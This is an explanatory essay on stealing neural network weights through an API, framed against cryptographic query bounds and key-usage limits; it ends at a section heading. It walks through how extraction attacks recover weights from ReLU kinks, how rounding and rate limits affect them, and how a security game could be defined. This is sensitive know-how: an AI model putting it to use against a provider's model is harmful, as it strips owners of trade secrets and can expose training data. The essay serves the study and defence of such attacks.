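# Cryptographic query bounds and the extraction of neural network weights through an API

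## What does it mean to extract a model's weights through an API?

Model extraction means reconstructing a machine-learning model using only the ability to send it inputs and read its outputs. Typically, a company trains a neural network, keeps it on its own servers and sells access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software submit inputs and receive outputs. The customer never sees the weights, the learned numbers that determine what the network computes. But the outputs depend on the weights, so a customer who chooses inputs well can sometimes work out the weights from the outputs.

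Cryptographers have long studied a similar problem. They assume that an attacker knows a cipher's design but not its key, and they limit what the attacker can achieve with a given number of queries by proving or estimating a bound. Whether anyone can state a comparable bound for a neural network behind an API depends partly on mathematics and partly on how we define "having the model", since some definitions are much easier to satisfy than others.

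### A network small enough to write out

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called its bias (which also counts as a weight), and applies a fixed function to the sum. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is max(0, x), which turns a negative sum into zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged. The last layer usually outputs its weighted sum without applying ReLU.

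Here is a complete network with one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ and h₂, and one output y:

h₁ = max(0, x − 1)

h₂ = max(0, 2x − 6)

y = 3h₁ − 2h₂ − 3

Seven numbers define the network. When x is below 1, both sums are negative, so both neurons output zero and y = −3. Between 1 and 3, only the first neuron is active, so y = 3(x − 1) − 3, or 3x − 6. Above 3, both are active and y = 6 − x. The graph is flat, then rises with slope 3, then falls with slope −1. Each piece is straight because a weighted sum of straight lines is a straight line, so the graph can bend only where a ReLU changes state. An input at which a neuron switches between inactive and active is called a critical point, and this network has two, at x = 1 and x = 3.

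Larger networks behave the same way. With two inputs, the graph is made of flat panels, and the critical points of a first-layer neuron form a straight line across the input plane. With hundreds of inputs, as in an image with one input per pixel, they form a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the input space. A neuron's set of critical points is called its activation boundary. In deeper layers, a boundary bends where it crosses the boundary of an earlier neuron, because the later neuron's inputs have kinks there. Within any one panel, the whole network computes a single linear formula, however many layers it has.

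Now suppose the owner reports only "yes" when y is positive and "no" otherwise. In the small network, y crosses zero at x = 2 and x = 6. These two points make up the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the label changes. Neither is a critical point. A neuron switches on at x = 1, but the label is "no" on both sides, so someone who sees only labels cannot detect the switch there. In networks with two or more inputs, the decision boundary can cross an activation boundary. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) calls a point where they cross an intersection point. The decision boundary generally bends there, so labels alone can reveal some information about the neuron.

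### What comes back from the API

A network that sorts inputs into classes computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The provider can return the logits, the probabilities or just the name of the highest-scoring class, and each of these reveals less than the one before. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so they determine only the differences between logits. Labels determine even less because, as Ito and colleagues point out, they stay the same if all the logits are multiplied by the same positive number or if the same linear function of the input is added to each.

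Providers can also round the numbers they return. AWS's *DetectLabels*, the manual page for an Amazon image-recognition service, gives an example in which a picture of a lighthouse returns the label "lighthouse" with a confidence of 98.4629 per cent. The true value has more digits, which the customer never gets. Coarser rounding hides more. If the owner of the small network above rounded y to the nearest whole number, every input from 1.84 to 2.16 would return 0, and nobody could tell from a single answer where in that range the input lay.

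A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and some APIs return a few of these probabilities, as logarithms, along with the text. OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) describes an interface that returned up to five of the most likely tokens at each position. In one example, a model classified a headline about a tennis champion's debut with a symphony orchestra. It gave "Art" a log-probability of about −0.028 (a probability of 97 per cent) and "Sports" −4.278 (a little over one per cent). OpenAI's 2026 API reference still lists log-probabilities as an optional addition to text output.

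The provider also controls how fast the answers come. A rate limit caps a customer's use of the API within a fixed period. OpenAI counts requests and tokens per minute or per day, for each organization and its projects rather than for each user. Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* describes limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, again for each organization. A customer who exceeds one gets an error message with the time to wait before trying again. At 60 requests a minute, the sample figure in OpenAI's guide, a customer can send 86,400 requests a day and continue the next day. A rate limit therefore yields a query budget, the largest number of queries an attacker may ever make, only if something also bounds the attacker's time and number of accounts.

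### Why owners keep weights secret, and what an attacker may want

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) gives two reasons for keeping a model's weights secret. The first is that they are expensive to produce. Companies have to collect training data, train many models to find a good configuration, discard most of them, and pay for the final training run, so they treat the result as a trade secret. The second is that exposing the weights can harm security and privacy. A spammer who has a spam filter's weights can search at leisure for messages that the filter will pass. An attacker who has a face recognizer's weights can reconstruct identifiable pictures of people it learned to recognize, and one who has a language model's weights may be able to recover credit card numbers from its training text.

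Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, distinguish theft, where the attacker wants to use the model, from reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to prepare a further attack on the original. A thief may be content with a copy that does the task well. If the original spam filter wrongly discards appointment reminders from dentists, the thief would prefer a copy that lets them through. Jagielski and colleagues call this goal task accuracy and measure it against the correct answers. An attacker doing reconnaissance wants the copy to discard the reminders too, because a message that gets past the copy is useful only if it also gets past the original. This goal is fidelity, which means agreement with the original, including its mistakes, on a chosen distribution of inputs.

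The third and most demanding goal is to recover the weights. Doing so achieves the other two goals with almost no extra work, because the copy is exactly as accurate as the original and makes the same mistakes. It also lets the attacker inspect the model's internal workings.

Attackers usually pursue accuracy and fidelity by training a new model on inputs paired with the original's answers. Machine-learning researchers call this distillation, a common technique with many legitimate uses. It copies the original's behaviour, but the new model can have a different number of layers, and training adjusts its weights from random starting values. A network of ten neurons could trace the three straight pieces of the example above almost perfectly without containing any of the example's seven numbers in recognizable form.

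Training a replica on the owner's own data does not reproduce the original weights, because training involves chance and two runs on the same data end with different weights. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the training data and the training settings, and the best replica still matched the original on only 93.4 per cent of inputs. Direct recovery instead solves for the weights from the model's outputs, using the fact that the kinks of a ReLU network occur where its neurons switch on or off.

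### How close a copy has to be

Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so even a very good attack returns weights with small errors, and those errors spread to the outputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore use a definition with two tolerances. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if

Pr over x in S of [ |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The copy's outputs differ from the original's by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. If ε and δ are both zero, the copy matches the original exactly, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero.

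The small network shows how much equivalence depends on S. Suppose an attacker recovers everything about the original network f except its second neuron, so that the copy is g = 3h₁ − 3. The two are identical for inputs up to 3, because the missing neuron is inactive there. Above 3 they diverge quickly, and at x = 4 the original gives 2 while the copy gives 6. If S is the range from 0 to 3, g is a perfect copy, (0, 0)-equivalent to f, even though it lacks three of the seven weights. If S runs from 0 to 4 with all inputs equally likely, g is (0, 0.25)-equivalent. A copy can therefore have a small δ and still lack a neuron that rarely matters on the inputs in S, so a claim of equivalence means little unless S is also given.

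The test is weaker still when the API returns only labels. Ito and colleagues define functional equivalence in this case as agreement on the predicted class for all but a small fraction of inputs. By that standard, the copy with the missing neuron matches the original perfectly from x = 0 to x = 4, because f and g are positive on exactly the same inputs there, and its first wrong label is at x = 6.

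### What no number of queries can reveal

An attacker who knew the small network's output at every possible input still could not determine all seven of its weights. The kink at x = 1 shows that some neuron switches there, and the change of slope from 0 to 3 shows that this neuron's incoming weight times its outgoing weight is 3, but not how the 3 divides between them. The neuron could equally be max(0, 2x − 2) with an outgoing weight of 1.5, or max(0, 5x − 5) with an outgoing weight of 0.6, and y would be the same for every x. The attacker also could not tell which neuron is the "first", because swapping h₁ and h₂ along with their outgoing weights leaves the sum unchanged. The outputs determine only five facts about the seven weights: the positions of the two kinks, the two changes of slope, and the height of the level stretch on the left.

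The scaling factor has to be positive. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weight and bias by −1 makes it active below x = 1 instead of above it, which gives a different function. An attacker must therefore find a neuron's sign, but doesn't need to find its original scale.

Jagielski and colleagues call exact extraction, the recovery of the owner's exact weights, a strawman because these symmetries make it impossible for ReLU networks. They add that a dead neuron, which never contributes to the output, could have almost any weights, and no query would reveal them. Recovering the weights can therefore only mean recovering them up to the order and scale of the neurons. An attacker loses nothing by this, since every version computes the same function.

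For many networks, the function determines the weights up to the order and scale of the hidden neurons. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, prove that every fully connected ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer has a whole region of weight settings that the function determines up to these two symmetries. The function of such an architecture can therefore vary in at most as many independent directions as there are weights minus hidden neurons, since each hidden neuron has one free scale. (The small network has too few inputs for the theorem, but the same subtraction, seven minus two, gives its five facts.) They also construct exceptions, networks from which no neuron can be removed but whose weights can change continuously, beyond any rescaling, without altering the function. An attacker with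 a perfect functional copy of such a network still could not tell which weights the owner has.

### From learning theory to cryptanalysis

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, trace the study of extraction to Baum (1991), in *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries*. Baum proved that a learner who can choose inputs and have an oracle label them can efficiently learn two-layer networks of up to four hidden threshold neurons, which are simple on-off units. He was interested in training networks rather than stealing them, and imagined that the oracle might be a human expert. Baum and Lang, in *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, contrast this with an earlier theorem that finding such networks from given examples alone is NP-hard, and so believed to be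 intractable in the worst case. Two years later Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, showed that for typical networks with a smooth activation function (tanh), complete knowledge of the outputs determines the architecture and all the weights "up to obvious symmetries". Complete knowledge means the outputs for infinitely many inputs, so the theorem doesn't tell us how many queries an attacker would need. In 2016 Tramèr and colleagues treated extraction as a security problem, and gave techniques for building working imitations of a model from its predictions and, for purely linear models, functionally equivalent copies. Jagielski and colleagues then extended direct recovery to networks with one hidden layer in practice, and in 2020 Carlini and colleagues proposed to treat the whole subject as "a cryptanalytic problem in disguise". A network's secret weights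 correspond to a cipher's secret key, and in both cases the attacker picks inputs and studies outputs. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand such an attacker, even though that was their main aim. Carlini and colleagues thought it would be deeply surprising if networks, which are trained for accuracy, turned out to be resistant anyway.

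## How do cryptographers limit what an attacker learns from a given number of queries?

Cryptographers can't stop an attacker from collecting a system's answers. Anyone on the same network can record encrypted traffic, and some attackers can also get the system to encrypt messages they choose. Cryptographers therefore try to show that an attacker with fewer than a certain number of answers gains almost nothing from them. This requires exact rules for what the attacker knows at the start, what the attacker may ask and what counts as success.

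### What the attacker already knows

Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and can fall into enemy hands without harm. The third is that the correspondents can remember the key without written notes and change it whenever they like. By secrecy he meant the secrecy of tables, codebooks and machines, not of the key. He argued that if a cipher is safe only while its codebook stays secret, only the top commanders can use it, because any officer who carries the codebook may lose it in battle. He wanted the French army to adopt a method that it could teach openly in its schools and that neighbouring countries could copy.

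Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) makes the same assumption, that "the enemy knows the system being used". Shannon expected the objection that real codebreakers often don't know the system. He replied that the assumption is pessimistic and therefore safe, and that it comes true in the long run, since a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. He added that uncertainty about the system can be treated as part of the key. If an enemy can't tell which of three equally likely ciphers is in use, each with the same number of keys, the enemy has three times as many keys to consider. Making the key two bits longer would give the enemy four times as many.

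Cryptographers now call this rule Kerckhoffs's principle. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) concludes from it that every secret is a potential point of failure, so a system should have few secrets, and they should be easy to replace. Two people can replace a leaked key in seconds, but if a design leaks, they may have to replace every machine that uses it. Publishing a design also lets outside experts look for faults before anyone depends on it.

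### The key-recovery game

A block cipher uses a key to scramble blocks of a fixed size. The most widely used is AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. AES turns each 128-bit block into another 128-bit block, and in AES-128 the key is also 128 bits long. Under any one key, two different blocks never produce the same output, because otherwise the receiver couldn't recover the original. Mathematicians call a function that rearranges a set in this way a permutation.

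Cryptographers measure a cipher's security with a game between a challenger and an attacker, who may use any algorithm. Heninger describes a simple version in lecture slides on block ciphers. The challenger picks a random key and keeps it secret. The attacker, who knows the cipher's whole design, submits a block and gets back its encryption, and may do this q times. The attacker then guesses the key and wins if the guess is correct. The attacker's advantage is the probability of winning, which is 2^-128 for a blind guess at an AES-128 key.

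Attackers may choose each block after seeing all the earlier answers, and this can help them break the cipher. In *Pseudorandom Functions*, a chapter of their lecture notes, Bellare and Rogaway ask students to design a cipher that resists any attacker who chooses every query in advance but can be broken with two queries by an attacker who adapts. One solution is a cipher that encrypts some fixed block to a second block, whose own encryption reveals the key. An attacker who had to choose both queries in advance would almost certainly miss the second block.

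Games of this kind also apply outside encryption. *Reasoning about Probabilistic Defense Mechanisms against Remote Attacks* (Ochoa, Banescu and colleagues, 2017) uses them to bound an attacker's chance of defeating software defences that depend on random secrets. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (Keeler and Smyth, 2026) defines electronic ballot secrecy as a game.

### Telling a cipher from a random function

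A cipher can hide its key completely and still fail to protect messages. Bellare and Rogaway give the example of a "cipher" that ignores its key and returns every block unchanged, so anyone who intercepts a message can read it. Its answers contain no information about the key, so even an attacker with unlimited queries and computing time can only guess the key blindly.

A second game catches this failure. Bellare and Rogaway ask the reader to imagine sitting in a room with a terminal. You type in a block and an answer comes back from a computer outside. That computer runs one of two things: the cipher with a random secret key, or a function chosen completely at random. To run a random function, it draws a fresh random block for each new input, notes it in a table, and gives the same answer if the input comes up again. After q queries you have to bet on which of the two you have been talking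 to. Your advantage is

Pr[you bet "cipher" when it is the cipher] − Pr[you bet "cipher" when it is random].

An attacker who guesses by tossing a coin has an advantage of zero, and one who is always right has an advantage of one. If every attacker with realistic resources has an advantage close to zero, the cipher is a pseudorandom function. In a variant of this test, the random side never gives the same output for two different inputs, so it behaves like a random permutation. A cipher that passes this variant is a pseudorandom permutation.

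One of Bellare and Rogaway's exercises describes a toy cipher small enough that we can work out exactly how well an attacker can tell it from a random permutation of its blocks. The blocks are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3, and there are eight keys. If the numbers are written in order at the corners of a square, each key corresponds to one of the eight ways of turning the square or flipping it over.

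With one query the attacker cannot tell the cipher from a random permutation, because both give all four outputs with equal probability. With two queries the attacker can ask for the outputs of 0 and 2, which sit at opposite corners. Turning or flipping a square keeps opposite corners opposite, so the cipher's two outputs are always opposite. A random permutation gives opposite outputs only one time in three. An attacker who guesses "cipher" whenever the outputs are opposite therefore has an advantage of 1 − 1/3, or 2/3. A third or fourth query adds nothing, because every permutation that keeps 0 and 2 opposite is one of the cipher's eight. Even with unlimited computing power, the best possible advantage is 0 for one query and 2/3 for two or more.

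### Why this is the stricter test

An attacker who can recover a key can also win the second game. The attacker runs the key-recovery method and checks the resulting key against one new input. If the computer answering the queries is running the cipher, the check succeeds at least as often as the method finds the right key. If it is running a random function with n-bit outputs, the check succeeds only by luck, with probability 2^-n. Bellare and Rogaway conclude that an attacker's advantage at key recovery with q queries is at most the best advantage at recognizing the cipher with q + 1 queries and slightly more time, plus 2^-n. A cipher that nobody can recognize therefore also keeps its key secret. The converse is false, because a cipher that ignores its key and simply returns its input never reveals the key, yet a single query exposes the cipher almost with certainty.

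Another of their examples shows that a long key can still be easy to recover. The key is 16,384 bits, arranged as a table of 128 rows and 128 columns. The cipher multiplies the table by the input and keeps only whether each sum is odd or even. The key is too long to guess, but an input with a single 1 in it returns one whole column of the table, so 128 queries recover everything. Recognizing this cipher takes one query, because an input of all zeros always returns all zeros.

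Bellare and Rogaway propose pseudorandomness as a single property from which the security of the cipher's ordinary uses follows. They say that if someone breaks a cipher as a pseudorandom function, its users should look for a replacement even if nobody can find the key. The lecture slides *Pseudo-Random Functions* compare the idea to Turing's test for intelligence, in which a judge also tries to tell the candidate from the real thing. Pseudorandom functions don't have to be ciphers, and some neural networks can compute them.

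### Counting queries apart from time

The first definitions of pseudorandomness, by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, describe what happens as keys grow longer without limit. If an attacker's running time grows only polynomially with the key length, its advantage must shrink towards zero faster than the inverse of any polynomial. These definitions are useful for theory, but an engineer can't use them to work out how much data is safe to encrypt with a 128-bit key.

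In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (1997), Bellare, Desai and colleagues write the advantage as an explicit function of the attacker's resources, an approach called concrete security. Adv(t, q) is the largest advantage any attacker can reach with computing time t and at most q queries. Theorists had usually ignored q because each query takes some time, so q can't exceed t. Bellare and colleagues keep the two separate because answers from the system are usually harder to get than computing time. An attacker can rent more computers but can't see more encrypted blocks than the defender produces.

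DES, the American encryption standard before AES, shows why queries and computation need separate limits. Its key has 56 bits. As Bellare and Rogaway describe, an attacker who tries every key needs just two queries, but about 2^55 computations of the cipher. Linear cryptanalysis succeeds at least half the time with about 2^44 computations, but it also needs 2^44 queries. If the owner changed the key after every million blocks (about 2^20), an attacker could not get enough queries under one key for linear cryptanalysis, but could try every key as easily as before. Even with a cap on queries, the key must be long enough to make that search infeasible.

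For AES, Bellare and Rogaway suggest that the advantage at telling the cipher from a random function is at most about

c · (t/T) / 2^128 + q² / 2^128,

where T is the time of one AES computation and c is a small constant. The first term covers trying keys and depends only on time. The second covers collecting answers and depends only on queries. With c equal to 1, an attacker who could afford 2^80 computations and 2^40 queries would have an advantage of at most 2^-48 from each term. Bellare and Rogaway stress that the formula is a conjecture. The term in q, however, comes from something that anyone can prove.

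### The switching lemma

A block cipher never gives the same output for two different inputs, but a random function sometimes does. The attacker can therefore submit many different blocks and look for a repeated output, which would show that the computer isn't running a cipher.

How often will this happen? Among q answers there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs. If each answer is a random string of n bits, any given pair matches with probability 2^-n. The chance that at least one pair matches is at most the sum of these probabilities,

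q(q − 1) / 2^(n+1).

As long as no two different queries get the same answer, a random function and a random permutation are indistinguishable, because each new answer is equally likely to be any string that has not appeared. An attacker's advantage in telling them apart is therefore at most the probability that the function repeats an answer, however the attacker chooses the queries. Cryptographers call this result the switching lemma, because it lets them replace a permutation with a function in a proof, changing the attacker's advantage by at most this probability. The same counting of pairs explains why two people in a group of 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday, since 23 people form 253 pairs.

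AES has 128-bit blocks. If the attacker sees 2^48 blocks (about 4.5 petabytes), the bound is 2^96/2^129, or 2^-33, roughly one chance in 8.6 billion. For a cipher with 64-bit blocks, such as DES, the bound reaches 2^64/2^65, or one half, after 2^32 blocks, which is only 34 gigabytes. The exact chance of a repeat is then about 39 per cent. The bound does not depend on the length of the key, so a cipher with 64-bit blocks and a thousand-bit key would have the same weakness.

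A better proof cannot lower the upper bound much. Bellare and Rogaway show that an attacker who only looks for repeats reaches an advantage of at least 0.3 · q(q − 1)/2^n, provided q is not much larger than 2^(n/2). The upper and lower bounds therefore differ by less than a factor of two.

### Limits on each key

Standards bodies turn these formulas into rules by choosing an acceptable risk and solving for the amount of data. GCM (Galois/Counter Mode), a common way of using AES to encrypt and authenticate messages, needs a nonce for each message. This is a number that the sender must not use twice with the same key, because a repeat can expose the contents of both messages. Many systems pick nonces at random, and NIST limits them to 2^32 encryptions per key. NIST noted in January 2025 that heavy users may therefore have to change keys frequently. GCM nonces normally have 96 bits, so by the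 same counting of pairs, the chance of a repeat at this limit is 2^64/2^97, or about 2^-33.

The *Limits on Key Usage* section of TLS 1.3, the protocol that protects most web traffic, allows a connection to carry up to 2^24.5 full-size records (about 24 million) under AES-GCM, with a safety margin of about 2^-57. A full-size record holds 2^14 bytes, or 1,024 AES blocks, so the limit is about 390 gigabytes. For that many blocks, the switching formula alone gives 2^-60, about one-eighth of the standard's figure, which covers forged messages as well as exposed ones.

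Before reaching the limit, the two computers agree on a new key and start counting again. This works because the absence of repeats is evidence only within a single permutation. Two independent keys define two independent permutations, which may give the same output for different inputs, just as a random function may. The risks from the separate keys add up, but the total is still smaller than the risk from using one key throughout. If the 2^48 blocks of the earlier example are spread over 1,024 keys, the bound for each key is 2^-53 and the total is 2^-43, about a thousand times smaller than with one key. Kerckhoffs also regarded a changeable key as essential, since an enemy who works out one key can at once read every other message sent under it, but he warned generals not to count on changing keys in the middle of a long campaign. Computers can change keys more easily. In *AEAD Limits*,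 a draft guide for internet engineers, Günther and colleagues (2026) recommend basing the limit on something a program can readily measure, such as the number of messages, the volume of data or the time elapsed.

A new key doesn't reset every count, however. *New confidentiality and integrity limits*, a proposal for the internet protocol QUIC, sets a separate limit for each key on how much data it can encrypt, to keep messages secret. But it counts failed forgeries across all keys in a connection, because an attacker needs only one forgery to succeed, under any key.

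Designers can also raise the limits by using larger blocks. NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments on SP 800-38D* (June 2026) proposed a wider version of GCM built on a cipher with 256-bit blocks. With blocks of that size, the switching bound for 2^48 queries falls from 2^-33 to 2^-161. One part of the new design is still undecided, and NIST (2026) warns that one option for it would require much lower limits on total data, message length and the number of encryptions per key.

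### What the proofs leave to assumption

All of these limits combine a proof with an assumption. Bellare and colleagues analyse a method that encrypts a message by applying a keyed function F to a run of consecutive numbers, starting at a random place, and adding the results to the message. They prove that an attacker who sees q messages with n blocks in total has an advantage of at most

2 · Adv_F(t, n) + n(q − 1) / 2^l,

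where l is the length of F's input in bits. The second term is the chance that the number ranges of two messages overlap, and it holds for any amount of computing. If the sender keeps a counter and never uses a number twice, the second term disappears altogether. The first term is the advantage at telling F from a random function, and the proof supplies no value for it. When F is AES, engineers have to assume that the value is small. *Limits on Key Usage* is explicit about this: its figures hold only if AES has no weaknesses.

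Shannon proved that perfect secrecy is possible, meaning that even an attacker with unlimited time learns nothing about a message's content by intercepting it. But it requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, which in practice means a key as long as everything the sender will ever encrypt. With a short key, an attacker soon has enough information to determine the key. Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of English, encrypted by replacing each letter with another, normally leave only one solution. For AES-128, two queries are normally enough, since they return 256 bits and the key has only 128. An attacker with unlimited computing power could then find the key by trying every possibility. AES is secure against other attackers because there is no known way to find the key much faster than by trying keys one at a time, though nobody has proved that no faster way exists.

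The evidence that a cipher is secure comes from failed attacks on it. Researchers attack weakened versions to see how close they can get to breaking the full cipher. AES-128 applies the same scrambling step in ten rounds. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack by the AI model Claude Mythos Preview on a seven-round version. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one. It builds on work that assumes the attacker can choose 2^105 blocks and see their encryptions, which is far more data than anyone has ever stored. The full cipher remains unbroken after 25 years of such work, which is a good reason to trust it.

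But estimates that rest on the best known attack can drop suddenly. LEA, a cipher for small devices, has 24 rounds, and the best published attack on 13 of them needed 2^98 pairs of blocks. That was the lowest number anyone had found, and no theorem showed that an attack needed that many. Anthropic's model then found an attack on 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2^30 blocks and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. The remaining 11 rounds still protect the full cipher.

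HAWK had a smaller security margin. It was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving who sent a message, and a candidate in NIST's search for signatures that quantum computers can't forge. Its security depended on the difficulty of a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. After HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years, Mythos Preview, working with one Anthropic researcher, found a symmetry in its lattice that nobody had exploited. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in computing charges. For the smallest version, HAWK-256, the expected amount of computation needed to recover the key fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its intended security, which would remove much of its appeal. Its designers withdrew it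 before it was in use anywhere. Wetmore (2026) recounts this in *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* and thinks the review process worked as intended.

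## How would that definition read for a neural network?

A game for neural networks needs the same parts as a game for ciphers: a secret, an oracle, limits on the attacker and a rule for winning. Researchers have not agreed on such a game, and Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) complain in *Model Privacy* that work on extraction lacks a standard criterion for judging attacks and defences. But the published definitions have enough in common to suggest a natural version.

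A challenger draws the weights of a network f from a stated distribution and keeps them secret. The attacker knows the distribution, the architecture (the number of layers and the number of neurons in each) and any defence that the API applies. The attacker may send at most q inputs, choosing each one after seeing the earlier answers, and may compute for time t. The oracle runs each input through f, rounds the output if the defence includes rounding, and returns the result. The attacker then hands over a network g, and wins if g is (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent to f on a stated set of inputs S. The advantage is

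Adv(q, t) = max Pr[the attacker wins] − p₀,

where the maximum is over all attackers within the two limits, and p₀ is the best chance of winning with no queries. A security bound would be a formula that Adv(q, t) cannot exceed.

p₀ is negligible for a 128-bit key but can be large for a network. Suppose a bank's model flags one payment in a thousand as fraud, and a copy counts as equivalent if its labels agree with the model's on at least 99.9 per cent of payments. An attacker can then succeed without any queries by submitting a model that never flags anything.

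### What the definer has to choose

The definition draws the weights at random, even though the owner has only one network. If the network were fixed, a program that already contained its weights could print them and win with no queries. Nobody could write this program without first getting the weights, but it exists, so a maximum over all attackers includes it. A random draw solves this problem because no short program can contain the right answer to every draw. Cryptographers pick a random key for the same reason.

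Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, use no distribution. Under their definition, an extraction attack must succeed, with a stated probability, against every model in a public class. This is a reasonable requirement for an attack, but owners gain little from knowing that no such attack exists. It would mean only that each attacker fails against at least one model, possibly one that nobody would ever train. Wang and colleagues rate a defence by the attacker's error on the hardest function in a class, which has the same drawback. A guarantee averaged over a distribution protects an owner whose network is typical of that distribution.

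Knowing the architecture can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Carlini and colleagues assume the attacker knows it, and note that a few architectures account for most deployed models. Two results of Wang and colleagues show how much prior knowledge can matter. An attacker who knows that a function is a polynomial, and gets exact answers, can recover it perfectly from finitely many queries. If the attacker knows only that the function never changes faster than a certain rate, and chooses all n queries in advance, the worst-case squared error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−2/d), where d is the number of inputs. With 20 inputs, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many queries. A bound proved for this second kind of attacker would greatly overstate the safety of a network whose architecture is public.

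The attacker's knowledge of the defence matters too. *Information Design Against Gaming and Learning Adversaries* (2026) considers a system that accepts or rejects inputs according to a secret threshold, and refuses to answer when an input is within a certain distance of it. The refusals stop someone who already knows the threshold and wants a confirmed acceptance close to it. But they help someone searching for the threshold, because each refusal shows that it is nearby. To capture this, a security game has to count refusals as information the attacker receives.

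The game must also require the API to remain useful, since a provider could otherwise win by returning random noise. Wang and colleagues therefore compare defences only at equal "utility loss", the average error that a defence adds to an ordinary user's answers. *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) has a similar condition for defences that monitor the pattern of queries. It calls such a defence complete if honest customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and stops them from reverse-engineering the model.

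Carlini and colleagues give the attacker an oracle that accepts any input and returns the full output, computed with 64-bit numbers. A real API may reject strange inputs and round its answers. If it rounds to the nearest 0.01, each answer is within 0.005 of the network's true output, so for any ε of 0.005 or more, the attacker wins with a copy that merely reproduces the API's answers. For a smaller ε, the attacker has to find digits that no single answer contains. The choice of ε therefore has to take the rounding step into account.

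Queries and computing time need separate limits, as they do for ciphers. One step of the attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2020 determines the sign of every neuron in a layer. In the basic form of this step, the number of queries grows only in proportion to the size of the layer, but the attacker has to try every combination of signs. A layer of 20 neurons has about a million combinations, and a layer of 100 has 2^100, far too many to try. Under a definition that limited only queries, this attack would still count as efficient.

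Finally, ε, δ and S determine whether an attacker must recover the weights to win the game. With loose tolerances and a narrow set of inputs, the attacker can win with a distilled model that has a different architecture. For many networks, the function determines the weights up to the order and scale of the neurons, so matching the network exactly on every possible input amounts to recovering the weights to that extent.

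### How far the comparison with ciphers goes

Carlini and colleagues compare extraction to breaking a cipher with messages of the attacker's choice, but they also list three differences. One is that telling a cipher from a random function already counts as a break, whereas in extraction only "total breaks" that reveal actual weights are of interest.

Another difference is that a block cipher returns as many bits as it receives, while a network may turn a picture of 784 pixels into a single number. In this respect a network is more like a message authentication code, a keyed function that condenses a message into a short tag so that the receiver can detect tampering. The comparison is loose, however, because it should be infeasible to find a second message with the same tag, whereas a spam filter is supposed to give the same verdict on many different messages.

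The most important difference in practice is that networks calculate with rounded numbers. An attacker's small errors in one layer cause further errors in the next, so the extraction game needs a tolerance ε. The key-recovery game needs no tolerance because ciphers calculate exactly, which makes a guessed key either right or wrong.

The first problem for an owner who wants a bound is that trained weights, unlike AES keys, are not all equally likely. An attacker has no reason to try one AES key before another, but weights depend on the data and the training method, and the attacker may know a lot about both. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that run on a customer's own device. The owner starts from a public model, trains it further on private data, and scrambles the resulting weights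 before exposing them to the device's ordinary hardware. The attack described in the paper works partly because the scrambled weights still resemble those of the public model. The only secret in such a case is the change from the public weights, which may be much easier to guess than one would expect from the number of weights.

Theorists can avoid this problem by assuming a convenient distribution, such as independent random weights, but their bound then applies to networks that nobody has trained. The most faithful distribution is the one over weights that the owner's training program produces when run on the owner's data from a random starting point. Anyone with the program and the data can sample from this distribution, but it has no known formula that a proof could use.

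Networks also have no security parameter. In cryptography, this is a number, usually the length of the key, that a designer can raise to make attacks exponentially harder while slowing honest use only slightly. Making a network larger adds much less protection. Carlini and colleagues attacked two networks that each had 784 inputs and one hidden layer. The smaller had 25,120 weights and took about 2^19.2 queries to extract, and the larger had 100,480 weights and took about 2^21.5. The owner of the larger network has to store and run four times as many weights, and the attacker needs about five times as many queries, so the work grows at nearly the same rate for both.

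A provider also can't replace a network's weights the way a web browser replaces a key that is nearing its limit. Retraining from a new random start gives the network new weights and makes whatever an attacker had learned about the positions of the old kinks useless. But training is expensive, and the new network has to do the same job, so the old answers still predict most of the new ones. The devices that Zhou and colleagues study come closer to changing keys, since they scramble the weights in a new way every few rounds. But the underlying weights stay the same, and the attack combines observations from several scramblings.

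### Why answers should not look random

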